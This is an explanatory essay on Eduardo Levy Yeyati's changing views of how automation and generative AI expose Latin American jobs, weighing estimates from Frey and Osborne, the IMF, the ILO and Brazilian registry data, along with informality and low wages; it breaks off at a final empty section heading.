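# Eduardo Levy Yeyati on which Latin American jobs are exposed to automation

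## Early estimates of automatable jobs and Levy Yeyati's response, 2013–2019

Eduardo Levy Yeyati is an Argentine economist, born in Buenos Aires in 1965, who writes about how automation and artificial intelligence affect work in Latin America. He is a professor at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, where he was dean of the School of Government from 2017 to 2023, and a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington. He first became known for his work in finance. He was chief economist of Argentina's central bank in 2002, and with Federico Sturzenegger he built a widely used classification of exchange-rate regimes based on what countries do rather than what they announce. He came to technology later, through labour economics, because much of what he saw happening to work had to do with technological change, as he explained in El Cronista's *El riesgo de quedar en offside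 laboral frente a la IA*.

This part of Levy Yeyati's work concerns exposure, the share of a job's tasks, or of a country's jobs, that a technology could technically perform or change. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss, because a machine that can do a task may still cost more than the person who does it now. Many economists measure exposure with the task approach, treating a job as a bundle of tasks and assessing which of them a machine can do. Informality complicates the analysis in Latin America. Informal workers are unregistered employees or small-scale self-employed people who work outside labour law and social security. The two estimates that dominated the debate when Levy Yeyati joined it used data from rich countries and did not account for informality.

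### From 47 percent to 9 percent

The first estimate came from two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne (2013), who asked in *The Future of Employment* how many American jobs computers could take over. They compiled a list of 702 occupations from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes occupations by the tasks and abilities they involve. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of the 70 they felt surest about. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought that machines, given enough data, could do every task in it, and 0 otherwise.

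Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET ratings to represent what machines were still bad at. Three concern perception and handling (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces), two concern creativity (originality, fine arts), and four concern social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others). They then trained a Gaussian process classifier on the 70 labelled occupations to predict the labels from the ratings. For any occupation, the classifier computes a number *f*, which is higher the more the occupation's ratings resemble those of the occupations labelled 1. It converts *f* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), so an *f* of zero gives a probability of 0.5.

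The classifier reproduced the labels well in a hundred trials, each of which trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half. It averaged 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This score measures only agreement with the people who did the labelling. Nobody could check the labels against actual automation, which had mostly not happened yet.

Frey and Osborne then used the classifier to score all 702 occupations, including the 70 that already had labels. The score, which the literature calls automation risk, is the estimated probability that a machine could take over an occupation. Some scores are odd, such as the 0.94 for waiters and waitresses, whom the experts had given a 0. Frey and Osborne relied on the classifier to correct labels that were probably mistakes, though in this case the experts may well have been right. They called any score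 above 0.7 high risk. The high-risk occupations held 47 percent of US employment, or about 65 million jobs, which they thought machines could potentially do within "perhaps a decade or two". They did not consider whether using the machines would be profitable, and they did not forecast employment.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), three economists at German institutions, objected to scoring whole occupations, because people with the same job title do quite different tasks. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, they attached Frey and Osborne's scores to the American respondents in PIAAC, an OECD survey that asks adults what tasks they do at work. Because the survey records only broad occupational groups, each respondent had several candidate scores at first. The economists estimated how the scores varied with people's tasks, education, pay and type of firm, gave more weight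 to the candidates closest to the prediction, and repeated this until the weights stabilized. This gave each worker a predicted score. Cooperating with colleagues or influencing other people lowered it, while selling, exchanging information and working with the hands raised it.

With the same 70 percent cut-off, only 9 percent of American workers now counted as high risk. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9 percent, with Korea at 6 percent and Austria at 12 percent.

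Frey and Osborne's experts did not label bookkeeping clerks, but the classifier gave the occupation 0.98, so all of them count towards the 47 percent. A bookkeeper who enters invoices alone gets the same score as one who spends half the week with clients, sorting out what they owe. Under Arntz and colleagues' method, the one who deals with clients gets a lower score and may drop out of the high-risk group, depending on her other answers. In a separate US survey, Arntz and colleagues found that only 24 percent of bookkeeping clerks can do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. This is not the share they put at high risk, but it shows why a single score for everyone in an occupation misleads. Among retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne scored at 0.92, the figure is 4 percent.

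Some of the drop from 47 to 9 percent is probably statistical. Predictions from a regression cluster closer to the average than the scores used to fit it, so fewer of them exceed a fixed threshold of 70 percent, regardless of what people do at work. Arntz and colleagues found that scores moved away from both extremes, and they attributed this to the variety of tasks within occupations. That variety is real, but I would not attribute the whole gap to it.

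Both figures are now out of date because they rest on a 2013 judgement of what machines could do. Arntz and colleagues kept that judgement and changed only how they applied it to individual workers. At the time, chat programs could not fool the judges of a yearly Turing-test contest, and Frey and Osborne thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations for decades.

### What Levy Yeyati and Sartorio objected to

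In spring 2018, Levy Yeyati and Luca Sartorio, then his research assistant, discussed the estimates in "Technology and the Future of Work: Why Do We Care?", an essay for the Latin America Policy Journal. They surveyed existing findings without computing an exposure figure of their own. They cited both the 47 percent and 9 percent estimates but put little faith in either as a forecast.

The first difficulty they raise is deciding how much of a job a machine must be able to do before the job disappears. Domestic service, for example, survived the washing machine and the dishwasher. They cite the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, which found that machines could do everything in fewer than 5 percent of occupations, but at least 30 percent of the activities in 60 percent of them. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether automation threatens almost no occupations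 or more than half of them. The estimates also depend on the knowledge of a small number of experts and on how researchers weight their answers. In addition, firms may not adopt a workable technology because it costs too much or because law or custom prevents them.

Levy Yeyati and Sartorio's last objection is that nobody can tell whether 47 percent is a lot, or 9 percent a little, without knowing how many new jobs will appear. I think this is their most fundamental objection because no improvement in the data would resolve it. They concluded that it is "practically impossible" to say with confidence how many jobs in a given occupation will be lost by a given year.

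They still thought the rankings could help decide whom to retrain and where. They wrote that elder care and primary teaching look harder to replace than warehouse work. That is plausible, but even the order of occupations depends on the method. Frey and Osborne's table puts personal care aides at 0.74, in the high-risk group, below people who move freight by hand (0.85) but above stock clerks (0.64).

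### Why the middle, and why Latin America

With the totals so uncertain, what the two economists thought they knew was mostly about the past. In rich countries since the 1980s, high- and low-skilled occupations had grown as a share of employment while those in between had shrunk, a pattern called job polarization. The usual explanation is that computers take over routine tasks, which follow rules explicit enough to write down as instructions for a machine. Factory and clerical jobs involve many of these tasks. A manager's persuasion, a carer's empathy and a security guard's feel for an unfamiliar situation are not routine in this sense.

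Offshoring was the main rival explanation, since companies had moved many of the same mid-level jobs to poorer countries. Levy Yeyati and Sartorio favored technology as the explanation because offshoring explained much less once researchers accounted for technology.

Low-skilled service jobs multiplied, but their relative pay did not rise. The essay explains this partly by distinguishing substitution, where technology replaces a worker's tasks, from complementarity, where it makes the worker more productive. Software makes an engineer's hour worth more but barely changes a waiter's work. The essay uses the waiter as an example of someone safe from automation, although the classifier scored that job at 0.94. Clerks who lose their jobs can also become waiters far more easily than they can become engineers, and the extra competition holds down wages in low-skilled service jobs.

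Mass unemployment worried them less. They relied on a study by David Autor and Anna Salomons of 19 rich economies over four decades, in which higher productivity cut jobs in the industry concerned but added somewhat more in other industries, through cheaper inputs, new orders to suppliers and customers with money left to spend. They noted that this reassurance assumes automation arrives in one industry after another. If it came to all of them at once, there might be no other industries to add jobs. The joint essay left the question open, but Sartorio (2019), in *¿Qué sabemos (y qué no sabemos) sobre el futuro del trabajo?*, an article he wrote alone, called mass unemployment the threat that never was.

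Almost all of this evidence came from rich countries. The essay mentions one Inter-American Development Bank study that looked for polarization in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru in the 2000s and found it only in Chile and Mexico. The researchers thought the period was too short to draw firm conclusions.

They nevertheless rejected the view that technological unemployment is a problem only for rich countries. They argued that most of the region's workers do routine work at low or medium skill, and that "almost all" would probably fall in the most vulnerable two-thirds of the American skill ranking. This is the weakest step in the essay, because they offer no calculation for it. On their own chart, the occupations at the bottom of the American ranking gained employment, so having many workers near the bottom does not clearly put the region at risk.

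Their argument about informality holds up better, because it does not depend on the ranking. In rich countries, the worry is that freelance work will displace steady jobs that come with benefits. In Latin America, independent work is mostly informal work that pays below the minimum wage, done by people who cannot get anything else. Even if machines do not take over their tasks, they face new competition when salaried workers lose their jobs. As for timing, *Revolución digital y empleo en América Latina* (Levy Yeyati, 2020) still placed the region at an early stage of the technological revolution.

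### *Después del trabajo*

The essay draws on Levy Yeyati's book from the same year, *Después del trabajo. El empleo argentino en la cuarta revolución industrial* ("After Work"), about Argentine employment in what he calls the fourth industrial revolution. One chapter puts Argentine work "in the risk zone". According to Colabello (2019), Levy Yeyati considers an impact on Argentine jobs inevitable. Colabello's chapter-by-chapter review mentions no estimate of how many jobs machines could take. The only Argentine figure that the 2018 essay credits to the book is the share of independent workers who do only independent work, which is about 70 percent, against 44 percent in advanced economies. Bonavida Foschiatti (2020), not Levy Yeyati, computed an index of routine work in Argentine occupations, in *El riesgo de automatización en Argentina*.

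The book's concern with job quality stems from Argentine workers' qualifications and the country's system of social protection. The labour force has low to middling qualifications, and many students leave secondary school or university without finishing. Levy Yeyati distinguishes people already working from new entrants, and he thinks retraining existing workers, say a 40-year-old, is possible but rather improbable. If that is right, many displaced workers will end up in worse jobs. Social protection also depends on the employment contract. Both private firms and the state hire regular staff as *monotributistas*, self-employed people under a simplified tax regime with modest social security, and many other workers have no formal benefits. The employment rate could therefore hold steady even as protected jobs turn into unprotected ones.

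Levy Yeyati prefers the Scandinavian model. By Colabello's summary, firms there settle wages themselves, collective agreements cover safety, leave and training, and unions, employers and the state jointly run a training fund open to every employee. Levy Yeyati favors this over the American model, which deregulated without protection, and the German one, which kept strong protection for unionized industry but let precarious "mini-jobs" spread outside it. The book also has a chapter on universal income, including its cost and its effect on people's willingness to work. It ends with the hope that markets and a redistributing state will find a balance between growth and fairness. Colabello remarks drily that the worker does not appear in this search for a solution.

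### What he recommended in 2018

Levy Yeyati presented the book on 23 May 2018 at CARI, the Argentine Council for International Relations. Wakeman (2018), in *Presentation of the most recent book by Eduardo Levy Yeyati*, reports him as saying that the eight-hour day was heading for extinction, and that people fear this because they equate losing work with losing income. He called education vital but slow. He said that the workforce of the next twenty-five years consists of people already working, not high-school students, and that these workers lack training in their workplaces. This seems at odds with his doubts in the book about retraining a 40-year-old. Perhaps he thought training on the job more promising than a change of trade, but Wakeman's account does not make this clear.

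He was more specific that autumn in *Latin American Cities and the Future of Work*, an article for Americas Quarterly's last issue of 2018, published on 31 October (AS/COA, *Latin America's Urban Visionaries, in the New Issue of Americas Quarterly*, 2018). He asked for shorter university programmes, dual education (part classroom, part workplace) for the majority who drop out without a degree, and vocational training for workers whose jobs are exposed. He also wanted city governments to bring employers and the public sector together to decide what to teach, and to favour care, education, tourism and the creative industries. He had no data on which of these would resist automation. For art, he relied on Walter Benjamin's idea that an original has an "aura" no copy can reproduce, and he presented this as his own belief.

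El Cronista's *Levy Yeyati en IDEA* reports that at a later business conference, Levy Yeyati said he had made the same points there two years earlier, and he called Argentina "over-diagnosed and under-executed".

In the Americas Quarterly article, Levy Yeyati described polarization much as he and Sartorio had in the spring, but wrote that this view, which treated low- and high-skilled jobs as relatively safe, "needs to be revised". He argued that artificial intelligence was making low-skilled jobs such as driving and delivery partly automatable and, to a lesser extent, high-skilled ones such as those of physicians, accountants and programmers. This was four years before ChatGPT, and generative AI later led him to put more emphasis on the exposure of high-skilled jobs.

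## Generative AI changes his view of who is exposed, 2024–2025

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, reached a mass public with ChatGPT in late 2022. In his Americas Quarterly article *Why AI May Be Better for Latin America Than You Think*, Levy Yeyati recalled the consensus of a few years earlier that automation mainly threatened medium-skilled jobs, a view he and Sartorio had shared in their 2018 essay. He took a new report from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as one more reason to think that Latin America may lose less from AI than people had feared, although the region is poorly prepared for it.

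Levy Yeyati put the change more sharply in *Opening paths to good jobs*, an interview with Brookings when he rejoined it as a senior fellow. He contrasted the World Bank's 2016 prediction that developing countries were the most exposed to substitution with the IMF's opposite conclusion in 2024. His explanation was that economists used to think middle-skilled jobs would be replaced first, whereas generative AI competes with people on more sophisticated tasks. I think this is only part of the explanation, because the IMF also measured something different.

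### How the IMF ranked countries

In *Gen-AI*, the IMF economists Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) began with an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans that scores an occupation by how far the applications of AI overlap with the human abilities it requires. A high score does not indicate whether AI would replace the worker or help her, so they added a second index, of complementarity. It uses the social, ethical and physical setting of the work and the skill it requires to estimate how well an occupation is shielded from replacement. Judges and clerks both score high on exposure because AI handles text well, but only judges are shielded, because few societies would let unsupervised software issue rulings.

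An occupation counts as "high" on an index if it scores above the median. Surgeons, lawyers and judges are high on both exposure and shielding. Telemarketers have high exposure and little shielding, and dishwashers have low exposure. Cazzaniga and colleagues applied these categories to employment in 142 countries. The following results are percentages of all jobs.

| Country group | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | All high exposure |
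|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Emerging markets | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Low-income countries | 8 | 18 | 26 |

About 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. A finer classification gives 41 percent for Brazil, about 60 percent for the United States and almost 70 percent for the United Kingdom. Most of the difference between countries comes from their mix of occupations. The United Kingdom has many managers, professionals and clerks, India has many farmers and craftspeople, and Brazil lies in between. The calculation assumes that people in the same occupation do similar tasks everywhere.

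The 60 and 40 percent figures include jobs that AI would make more productive, so they are not forecasts of how many jobs it will replace. The middle column, which covers exposed jobs with low complementarity, is closest to what the World Bank had in mind. Rich countries still rank higher on it, but they lead emerging markets by only 9 percentage points. Poorer countries also have a worse mix of exposed jobs. Low-complementarity jobs make up 55 percent of exposed jobs in advanced economies, 60 percent in emerging markets and 69 percent in low-income countries.

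Generative AI also cannot account for the whole reversal. The exposure index dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and builds on measures of progress in fields such as image recognition and strategy games. It already gave educated workers high scores because it compares AI with mental abilities, which professional jobs use heavily. "High" means above the median, so the index only ranks occupations against each other, and the 40 percent would not necessarily change if AI became twice as good at everything.

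### The Robin Hood effect

Levy Yeyati expects AI to have a "Robin Hood effect", in which the most qualified workers lose ground to the less qualified. He reasons that knowledge is what separates the two groups, so a machine that supplies it to everyone removes the advantage. He calls this a mixed blessing. Inequality in labour income would probably fall, but so would the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital.

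Suppose a firm earns 100, of which an analyst gets 50, an assistant 20 and the owners 30. Software then makes the assistant nearly as useful as the analyst. The analyst's pay falls to 30 and the assistant's rises to 25. The analyst now earns 1.2 times as much as the assistant, down from 2.5 times, but their combined share of the firm's income falls from 70 to 55 percent, and the owners keep the rest. Whether households become more equal depends on who owns the firm.

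The IMF report he relies on for the country ranking does not support this forecast about wages. Cazzaniga and colleagues found that the jobs most at risk of displacement are spread fairly evenly across income levels, with a slight tilt towards better-paid workers in emerging markets. The jobs that AI would assist are concentrated among high earners, even more so in emerging markets than in rich countries. In their simulations, if AI strongly complements workers, high earners' labour income rises more than proportionally and wage inequality grows. They agree with him that sophisticated work is exposed, but they expect much of it to benefit from AI.

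The evidence for a Robin Hood effect is stronger among people who do the same job. Egana-delSol and Bravo-Ortega (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Transformations in Latin America*, describe a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of customer-service agents who received an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, and the less experienced and less skilled agents gained most. The quality of the best agents' conversations fell slightly. The assistant therefore narrowed the gap between strong and weak agents, but the study does not show that agents will catch up with workers in more skilled occupations, such as lawyers. Egana-delSol and Bravo-Ortega point out that demand could still shift towards occupations that employ more skilled people.

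### Documented and practical knowledge

Levy Yeyati also sees a limit to what AI can replace. In the interview, he argues that AI makes good use of knowledge recorded in numbers, images and language but does not reproduce what people learn through practice. Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* gives a longer version of the argument, based on a review he wrote with Sartorio and two other economists.

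The review covers 102 randomized trials of programmes meant to help people find work or earn more, such as vocational training and wage subsidies. The trials yielded 668 estimates of impact, which varied enormously and were statistically insignificant on average. For vocational training, the reviewers tried to explain the variation by programme design and the state of the economy. Longer courses, mentoring and a focus on a specific activity were all associated with better results. These and the other variables explained about 30 percent of the variation. The Brookings article suggests that much of the other 70 percent may reflect tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of experienced staff.

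Staff know-how may explain the remainder, but an unexplained remainder is weak evidence for any particular cause. It also includes sampling error and everything the reviewers did not measure, as the article partly concedes. Even if know-how accounts for much of it, the trials did not test whether AI could acquire that know-how. The article also quotes a ChatGPT response agreeing that it lacks practical experience, but this is not much evidence of anything. Finally, the article describes generative AI as a predictor built from past documents. Developers now also train models on the results of tasks they attempt, so the contrast between documents and practice is less clear than it was.

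The argument also complicates the Robin Hood effect. If AI replaces book learning but not experience, a recent law graduate is more exposed than a lawyer with thirty years of practice, though both are highly qualified. AI would then reduce the value of a degree more than that of seniority, which could widen the gap between older and younger professionals. The Brookings article similarly warns that people who leave hands-on practice to an algorithm may never gain the expertise that makes them useful alongside it.

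His more hopeful forecast depends on the same complementarity. Levy Yeyati expects fewer jobs, by which he means less demand for paid hours, but thinks the remaining jobs will be more productive and better paid if people adapt. Pay can rise while the labour share falls, as long as output grows faster than the total wage bill. Predicting fewer jobs is a clear change from 2018, when he and Sartorio relied on evidence that other industries had made up for the jobs lost to automation.

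### *Automatizados*

Levy Yeyati makes the departure explicit in *Automatizados* ("Automated"), a book about life and work in an age of artificial intelligence that he published with the economist Darío Judzik in May 2024 (Levy Yeyati and Judzik, 2024). La Voz de San Justo's interview with him, *El fin del trabajo, tal como lo conocemos, es posible y probable*, lists the book's four hypotheses: history will not repeat itself and there will be less work; technology can either free people or divide them; automation has human limits; and work does not vanish but becomes unpaid.

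The book's account of threatened occupations is qualitative, like his earlier work. In the interview with the news agency Noticias Argentinas, published in La Voz de San Justo, Levy Yeyati says that automation now replaces sophisticated intellectual skills as well as routine tasks. He expects software developers to fare better than programmers, because developers connect the technology with its users. He expects doctors to diagnose with AI and focus more on the patient. He thinks demand will also last for teachers, carers and therapists. He expects the same for artists, writers, athletes and craftspeople, because buyers will pay for a "certificate of humanity".

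Women hold most of the jobs in teaching and care. The book leaves open whether this is because women are better prepared for them or because of a cultural pattern that could change once men lose their jobs. The answer matters for the forecast because if displaced men moved into care work in large numbers, they could push down its pay, as displaced clerks did in low-skilled services in the 2018 account.

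Judzik describes the change of view in similar terms in El Marplatense's *Inteligencia artificial y trabajo*. He says that a couple of years earlier they had thought routine jobs requiring a mid-level education were the most threatened, but that AI was now replacing university-level tasks too. His list of safer work includes nursing, cooking and some creative work. He includes the creative work because he believes AI only makes a collage of its data, but that is no longer a safe assumption. He thinks slow adoption gives Argentina a few years to prepare, but that its workers will be more vulnerable when AI arrives because they have less training on average.

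If there is less paid work, people need another source of income. Judzik proposes a universal basic income, financed from part of the profits from the new technologies. This follows from the Robin Hood argument. When labour's share of income falls, more goes to owners, so a government that wants to replace wages has to tax the owners' income. Judzik also considers spreading the remaining hours so that everyone works less. Levy Yeyati is more cautious in the Brookings interview, where he calls labour income the key channel of distribution and wants to preserve it until someone finds another sustainable one. Neither gives a tax rate or a benefit level in these interviews, so it is hard to judge whether the profits would be enough, especially in a country that imports most of its AI, since the profits may go to foreign companies.

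### Call centres and back offices

In the Brookings interview, Levy Yeyati no longer sees middle-skilled workers as the first at risk from automation. Yet the Georgetown Americas Institute's *AI and the Future of Work in Latin America* (2025), an account of a discussion held on 27 May 2025, reports that he warned about routine middle-skilled jobs in manufacturing, call centres and back offices. This sounds like the consensus he had declared out of date.

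For call centres and back offices, the positions are compatible under the IMF's two indices. Professionals and clerks are both highly exposed, but clerks are much less shielded. AI can therefore affect higher-skilled workers than earlier automation did and still displace mid-skilled workers first. On this reading, his view of which workers AI can affect changed in 2024, but the outlook for clerks hardly improved.

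Losing these jobs would be serious for Latin America. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) points out that services and administrative occupations provided a large share of the growth in formal jobs over the past two decades because they were fairly easy to enter. Many are now among the jobs most exposed to generative AI. Someone without a professional degree who would have started in a call centre may have to look for informal work instead.

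But the reconciliation weakens the Robin Hood effect, because if judges and surgeons are shielded while clerks lose their jobs, the most qualified are not the main losers. Manufacturing is also harder to explain, because most manual production work has low exposure in the IMF's ranking. A warning about factory jobs therefore has to depend on the older argument about robots and routine tasks, or on a different kind of AI.

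### Evidence from Brazil and its neighbours

Data from Brazil allow a more direct test. In *AI in the Office and the Factory* (2025, revised June 2026), Gustavo de Souza uses the registry where Brazilian firms record their software to prove ownership. About 92 percent of software development firms had registered at least one program by 2016. De Souza collected every registered program that used AI. Of these, 48 percent are for clerical functions and 44 percent are for production activities, such as managing production or inspecting quality.

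He measured an occupation's exposure by comparing the text of its task descriptions with the descriptions of the software. Comparing exposure with employment directly could mislead, because developers may write programs for occupations that are already growing. He therefore used changes in the cost of developing AI that came from the United States, where new programming packages, manuals and tutorials made some kinds of software cheaper to write. These changes should be unrelated to the Brazilian labour market. In his checks, they did not predict Brazilian employment before the AI boom of the 2010s, and programming materials in Russian or Japanese did not predict AI development in Brazil.

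An increase of one standard deviation in exposure, a typical difference between occupations, raised an occupation's employment by about 2 percent and its wages, adjusted for workers' characteristics, by 0.8 percent. It also lowered the ratio of high earners' wages (the 90th percentile) to low earners' wages (the 10th) within the occupation by about 2 percent, for example from 5 to 4.9. Average earnings fell more in occupations that had initially paid well, which also narrowed the gaps between occupations.

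Wages became more equal, as Levy Yeyati predicted, but mostly for a different reason. Employment of managers and highly skilled professionals barely changed. Administrative employment fell by about 5 percent, especially among young people who process data, while production employment rose by about 5 percent. AI helped young and less educated production workers make decisions that had required expertise. De Souza gives the example of a firm whose software reads sensors on factory machines, predicts breakdowns and guides the operators. The software also automates maintenance and inventory planning.

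These results support the warning about back offices and contradict the one about manufacturing. So far, they also contradict the forecast of fewer jobs, because gains in production outweighed losses in offices. When de Souza replaced his measure with standard exposure indices, the estimated effect on employment became generally negative, because those indices give too much weight to office uses of AI and too little to production. The IMF's index is of this general type, so AI may affect factory workers more than its ranking implies.

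The registry includes generative tools up to 2024, but it covers software developed in Brazil, much of it for prediction and control. It is therefore weaker evidence of what happens when an accountant or a lawyer uses a foreign chatbot directly, the case Levy Yeyati has most in mind. De Souza's results on wages and employment also leave open whether the labour share will fall.

Egana-delSol and Bravo-Ortega cover more countries with a weaker design. They combined surveys of adults' skills and tasks in seven Latin American countries with two indices of AI exposure, one by Felten and colleagues and one that compares job descriptions with AI patents. Exposure rose with education, consistent with Levy Yeyati's revised view. In Mexico, teachers and health professionals were among the five most exposed groups, although Levy Yeyati and Judzik see teaching and nursing as relatively safe. Both can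 be right if AI mainly assists teachers and nurses, but these indices do not distinguish assistance from replacement.

The two economists then compared exposure with changes in employment and wages in Bolivia, Chile, Ecuador, Mexico and Peru, starting in 2011 or 2012 and ending between 2019 and 2023. One additional unit on the patent-based index was associated with 1.29 percent more employment growth, and the effect on wages was negative but statistically insignificant. Employment grew in the top and bottom fifths of the income distribution and shrank in the middle, which looks more like the old polarization than the "Robin Hood" pattern.

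Average income in the top fifth fell, which Egana-delSol and Bravo-Ortega attribute to new arrivals who earned less than the group's average. They think that everyone in the group may have become better off. Their regression adjusts for differences between countries, but it has nothing like the American cost changes that de Souza used to separate the effect of AI from other causes. Most of the period also came before ChatGPT, and highly exposed occupations may have grown simply because more people were finishing university.

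## How informality, low wages and different tasks change the estimates

According to the Georgetown Americas Institute, Levy Yeyati said at the Georgetown discussion in May 2025 that the region's high informality may shield certain occupations from immediate replacement. He said it also complicates the transition, because displaced workers often have no access to retraining or unemployment benefits. A street vendor, for example, has no employer who might replace her with software or pay into an insurance fund for her.

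Levy Yeyati has not measured how informality, low wages and differences in tasks change the exposure figures for Latin America. The calculations below are by other economists.

### The estimate before any correction

Brambilla, César and colleagues used household surveys of more than 2 million workers in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru for *The Asymmetric Risks of Automation in Latin America* (2022). They gave each worker the automation score that researchers had computed for the same occupation in rich countries. With Frey and Osborne's scores, 62 percent of jobs are at high risk, compared with 47 percent in the United States. With the scores of Arntz and colleagues, which account for differences in tasks within an occupation, the figure is 16.7 percent, compared with 9 percent in the OECD. Brambilla and colleagues prefer this lower estimate, which ranges from 15.4 percent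 in Chile to 18.4 percent in Mexico.

Latin America's estimated automation risk is higher than that of rich countries because a larger share of its people work in low- and middle-skilled occupations. On the preferred measure, the risk is 18.4 percent for unskilled workers, 19.5 percent for semi-skilled workers and 9.4 percent for skilled workers. Levy Yeyati and Sartorio's 2018 essay did not include this kind of calculation.

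The scores are least reliable for typical informal jobs. Frey and Osborne's method puts 94 percent of street vendors and similar workers at high risk, while the preferred method gives 29.9 percent. The rich-country data behind the preferred method contained no street vendors, so Brambilla and colleagues used the average for related occupations, such as shop sales and food preparation. The data also included very few farm labourers, so the researchers gave them the score for skilled farmers.

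### When low wages make a machine unprofitable

A firm that wants to minimize its costs automates a job when

machine cost per year / machine output per year < labour cost per year / worker output per year

Suppose a system for processing invoices costs $30,000 a year and handles 60,000 invoices, or 50 cents each. A clerk handles 30,000 a year. In a high-wage country where the clerk costs $45,000 a year, each invoice costs $1.50 in labour, so the firm buys the system. In a low-wage country where the clerk costs $9,000, each invoice costs 30 cents, so the firm keeps the clerk. The two clerks are equally exposed to automation, since the system can do the work in either country.

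The low-wage clerk's protection depends on the price of the system. If the price falls to $15,000 a year, each invoice costs 25 cents and the firm automates her job too. Her productivity also matters, because low wages protect a job only if output per worker is not equally low. If she handles only 15,000 invoices because her equipment is old, she costs 60 cents per invoice, and the system is cheaper even at its original price.

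The McKinsey Global Institute also argues that lower wages weaken the incentive to automate in Latin America. It adds that work there is more physical than in the United States and Europe, and that robots can cost more to deploy than software agents. If so, low wages should protect warehouse workers better than call-centre or back-office employees, whose jobs Levy Yeyati considers vulnerable.

The World Bank made a broader correction in its *World Development Report 2016*. Using Frey and Osborne's scores, it estimated that machines could technically do two-thirds of the jobs in the developing world. It then lowered its estimates to allow for slower adoption. According to Brookings (2017), the adjustment uses the economists Comin and Mestieri's measurements of how far poorer countries lagged in adopting earlier technologies. The World Bank also mentions lower wages, but these lags reflect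 wages only to the extent that cheap labour was one reason firms waited.

Adopting a technology twenty years late delays automation but does not rule it out, because workers face the same competition from machines twenty years later unless they have changed jobs by then. Past delays may also be a poor guide to AI, which firms can often use without installing new machinery. According to the IDB's *Will AI Boost Productivity—or Widen Inequality?* (2026), around 80 percent of firms in the region already use AI tools, but only 23 percent report economic benefits and 6 percent report a significant impact. The tools have spread quickly, but the changes in how firms work that could displace many people seem to be taking longer.

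### What informality protects, and what it costs

Informality may shield workers from automation mainly because informal firms invest little. Bakker, Chen and Vasilyev (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Boost Productivity in Latin America*, note that these firms are typically small, struggle to attract investment and lack the talent and scale that make new technology worthwhile. Brambilla and colleagues cite an extreme version of this argument by Weller and colleagues, who also started from 62 percent of jobs at risk. When they assumed that technology would not affect the informal sector at all, the figure fell to 24 percent. The difference shows how many of the jobs counted as at risk are informal, but not whether informality protects them, because the calculation assumes that it does.

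Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta's *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (2024), a joint study by the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank, examines exposure to generative AI in 22 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean. It uses an earlier ILO index, for which researchers asked GPT-4 to rate how feasible it was to automate 3,123 tasks. The paper puts total exposure at 30 to 40 percent of jobs. The study's announcement, reposted by eTrade for all as *Generative AI could transform millions of jobs in Latin America*, gives 26 to 38 percent. That range fits the paper's own categories better, since their upper limits add up to 38 percent.

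Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that only 2 to 5 percent of jobs are at risk of full automation. Another 8 to 12 percent could become more productive with AI (8 to 14 percent in the announcement). The largest category, which they call "the big unknown", covers the 14 to 21 percent of jobs where AI could either replace or assist workers as it develops. Exposed jobs are more often urban, formal and well paid, so informal workers are less directly threatened by AI but also less likely to benefit from it.

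To find out who could benefit from AI, Gmyrek and colleagues estimated how likely people were to use a computer at work, based on their occupation, personal characteristics and country, and applied these estimates to the household surveys. Nearly half of the jobs that AI could make more productive lacked the necessary digital access. The World Bank puts the number at up to 17 million. Because few jobs are at risk of full automation, poor digital access prevents few job losses, but it blocks a much larger number of potential gains. Workers whom the technology does not reach may keep their jobs but stay poor, a drawback that Levy Yeyati's remark about informality leaves out.

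Ciaschi, Falcone and colleagues (2025) looked at informality more directly in *The Potential Distributive Impact of AI-driven Labor Changes in Latin America*. The researchers, from CEDLAS at the National University of La Plata in Argentina, used household surveys from 14 countries. They counted as informal the self-employed, family workers and employees of firms with five or fewer people. By this definition, 52.2 percent of jobs in the region are informal, compared with 13.3 percent in the United States. The share ranges from 28.9 percent in Chile to 74.7 percent in Bolivia.

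Formal workers have higher average exposure than informal workers on all four AI exposure indices. On the GPT-4-based ILO index, which runs from 0 to 1, formal workers average 0.317 and informal workers 0.237 under the legal definition of informality. But the indices score occupations rather than individual workers, so a formal and an informal bookkeeper get the same score. The gap therefore reflects the different jobs informal workers do, such as farming and street vending, and is not evidence that informality would protect a bookkeeper.

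Ciaschi and colleagues therefore added a correction for each worker's circumstances. They gave a worker one point for an informal job, one for union membership and up to one for working in an occupation that is especially cheap relative to the United States. The average of the three numbers, φ, determines how far her exposure falls towards that of the least exposed occupation. At full strength, the formula is

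adjusted exposure = lowest exposure + (original exposure − lowest exposure) × (1 − φ)

Sales workers, for instance, score 4.94 on the version of the index that allows for complementarity, while the lowest score, for protective services, is 3.76. An informal sales worker who is not in a union and whose occupation is not especially low-paid has a φ of one third, which lowers her exposure to about 4.55, just above the unadjusted 4.50 for cleaners.

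Ciaschi and colleagues calculated this correction only for Brazil, where the survey also records union membership. Informality lowered exposure most among less educated workers, while unions and relative wages protected the more educated. Overall, the correction was slightly larger for the more educated. It does not measure how much these factors protect workers, because the researchers chose the three equal weights and the overall strength of the correction rather than estimating them from firms' behaviour. Union membership is a weak reason to expect less automation than in the United States, since it averages 9.4 percent of employees in the Latin American countries with data and 10.9 percent in the United States.

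### What happens to people who lose their jobs

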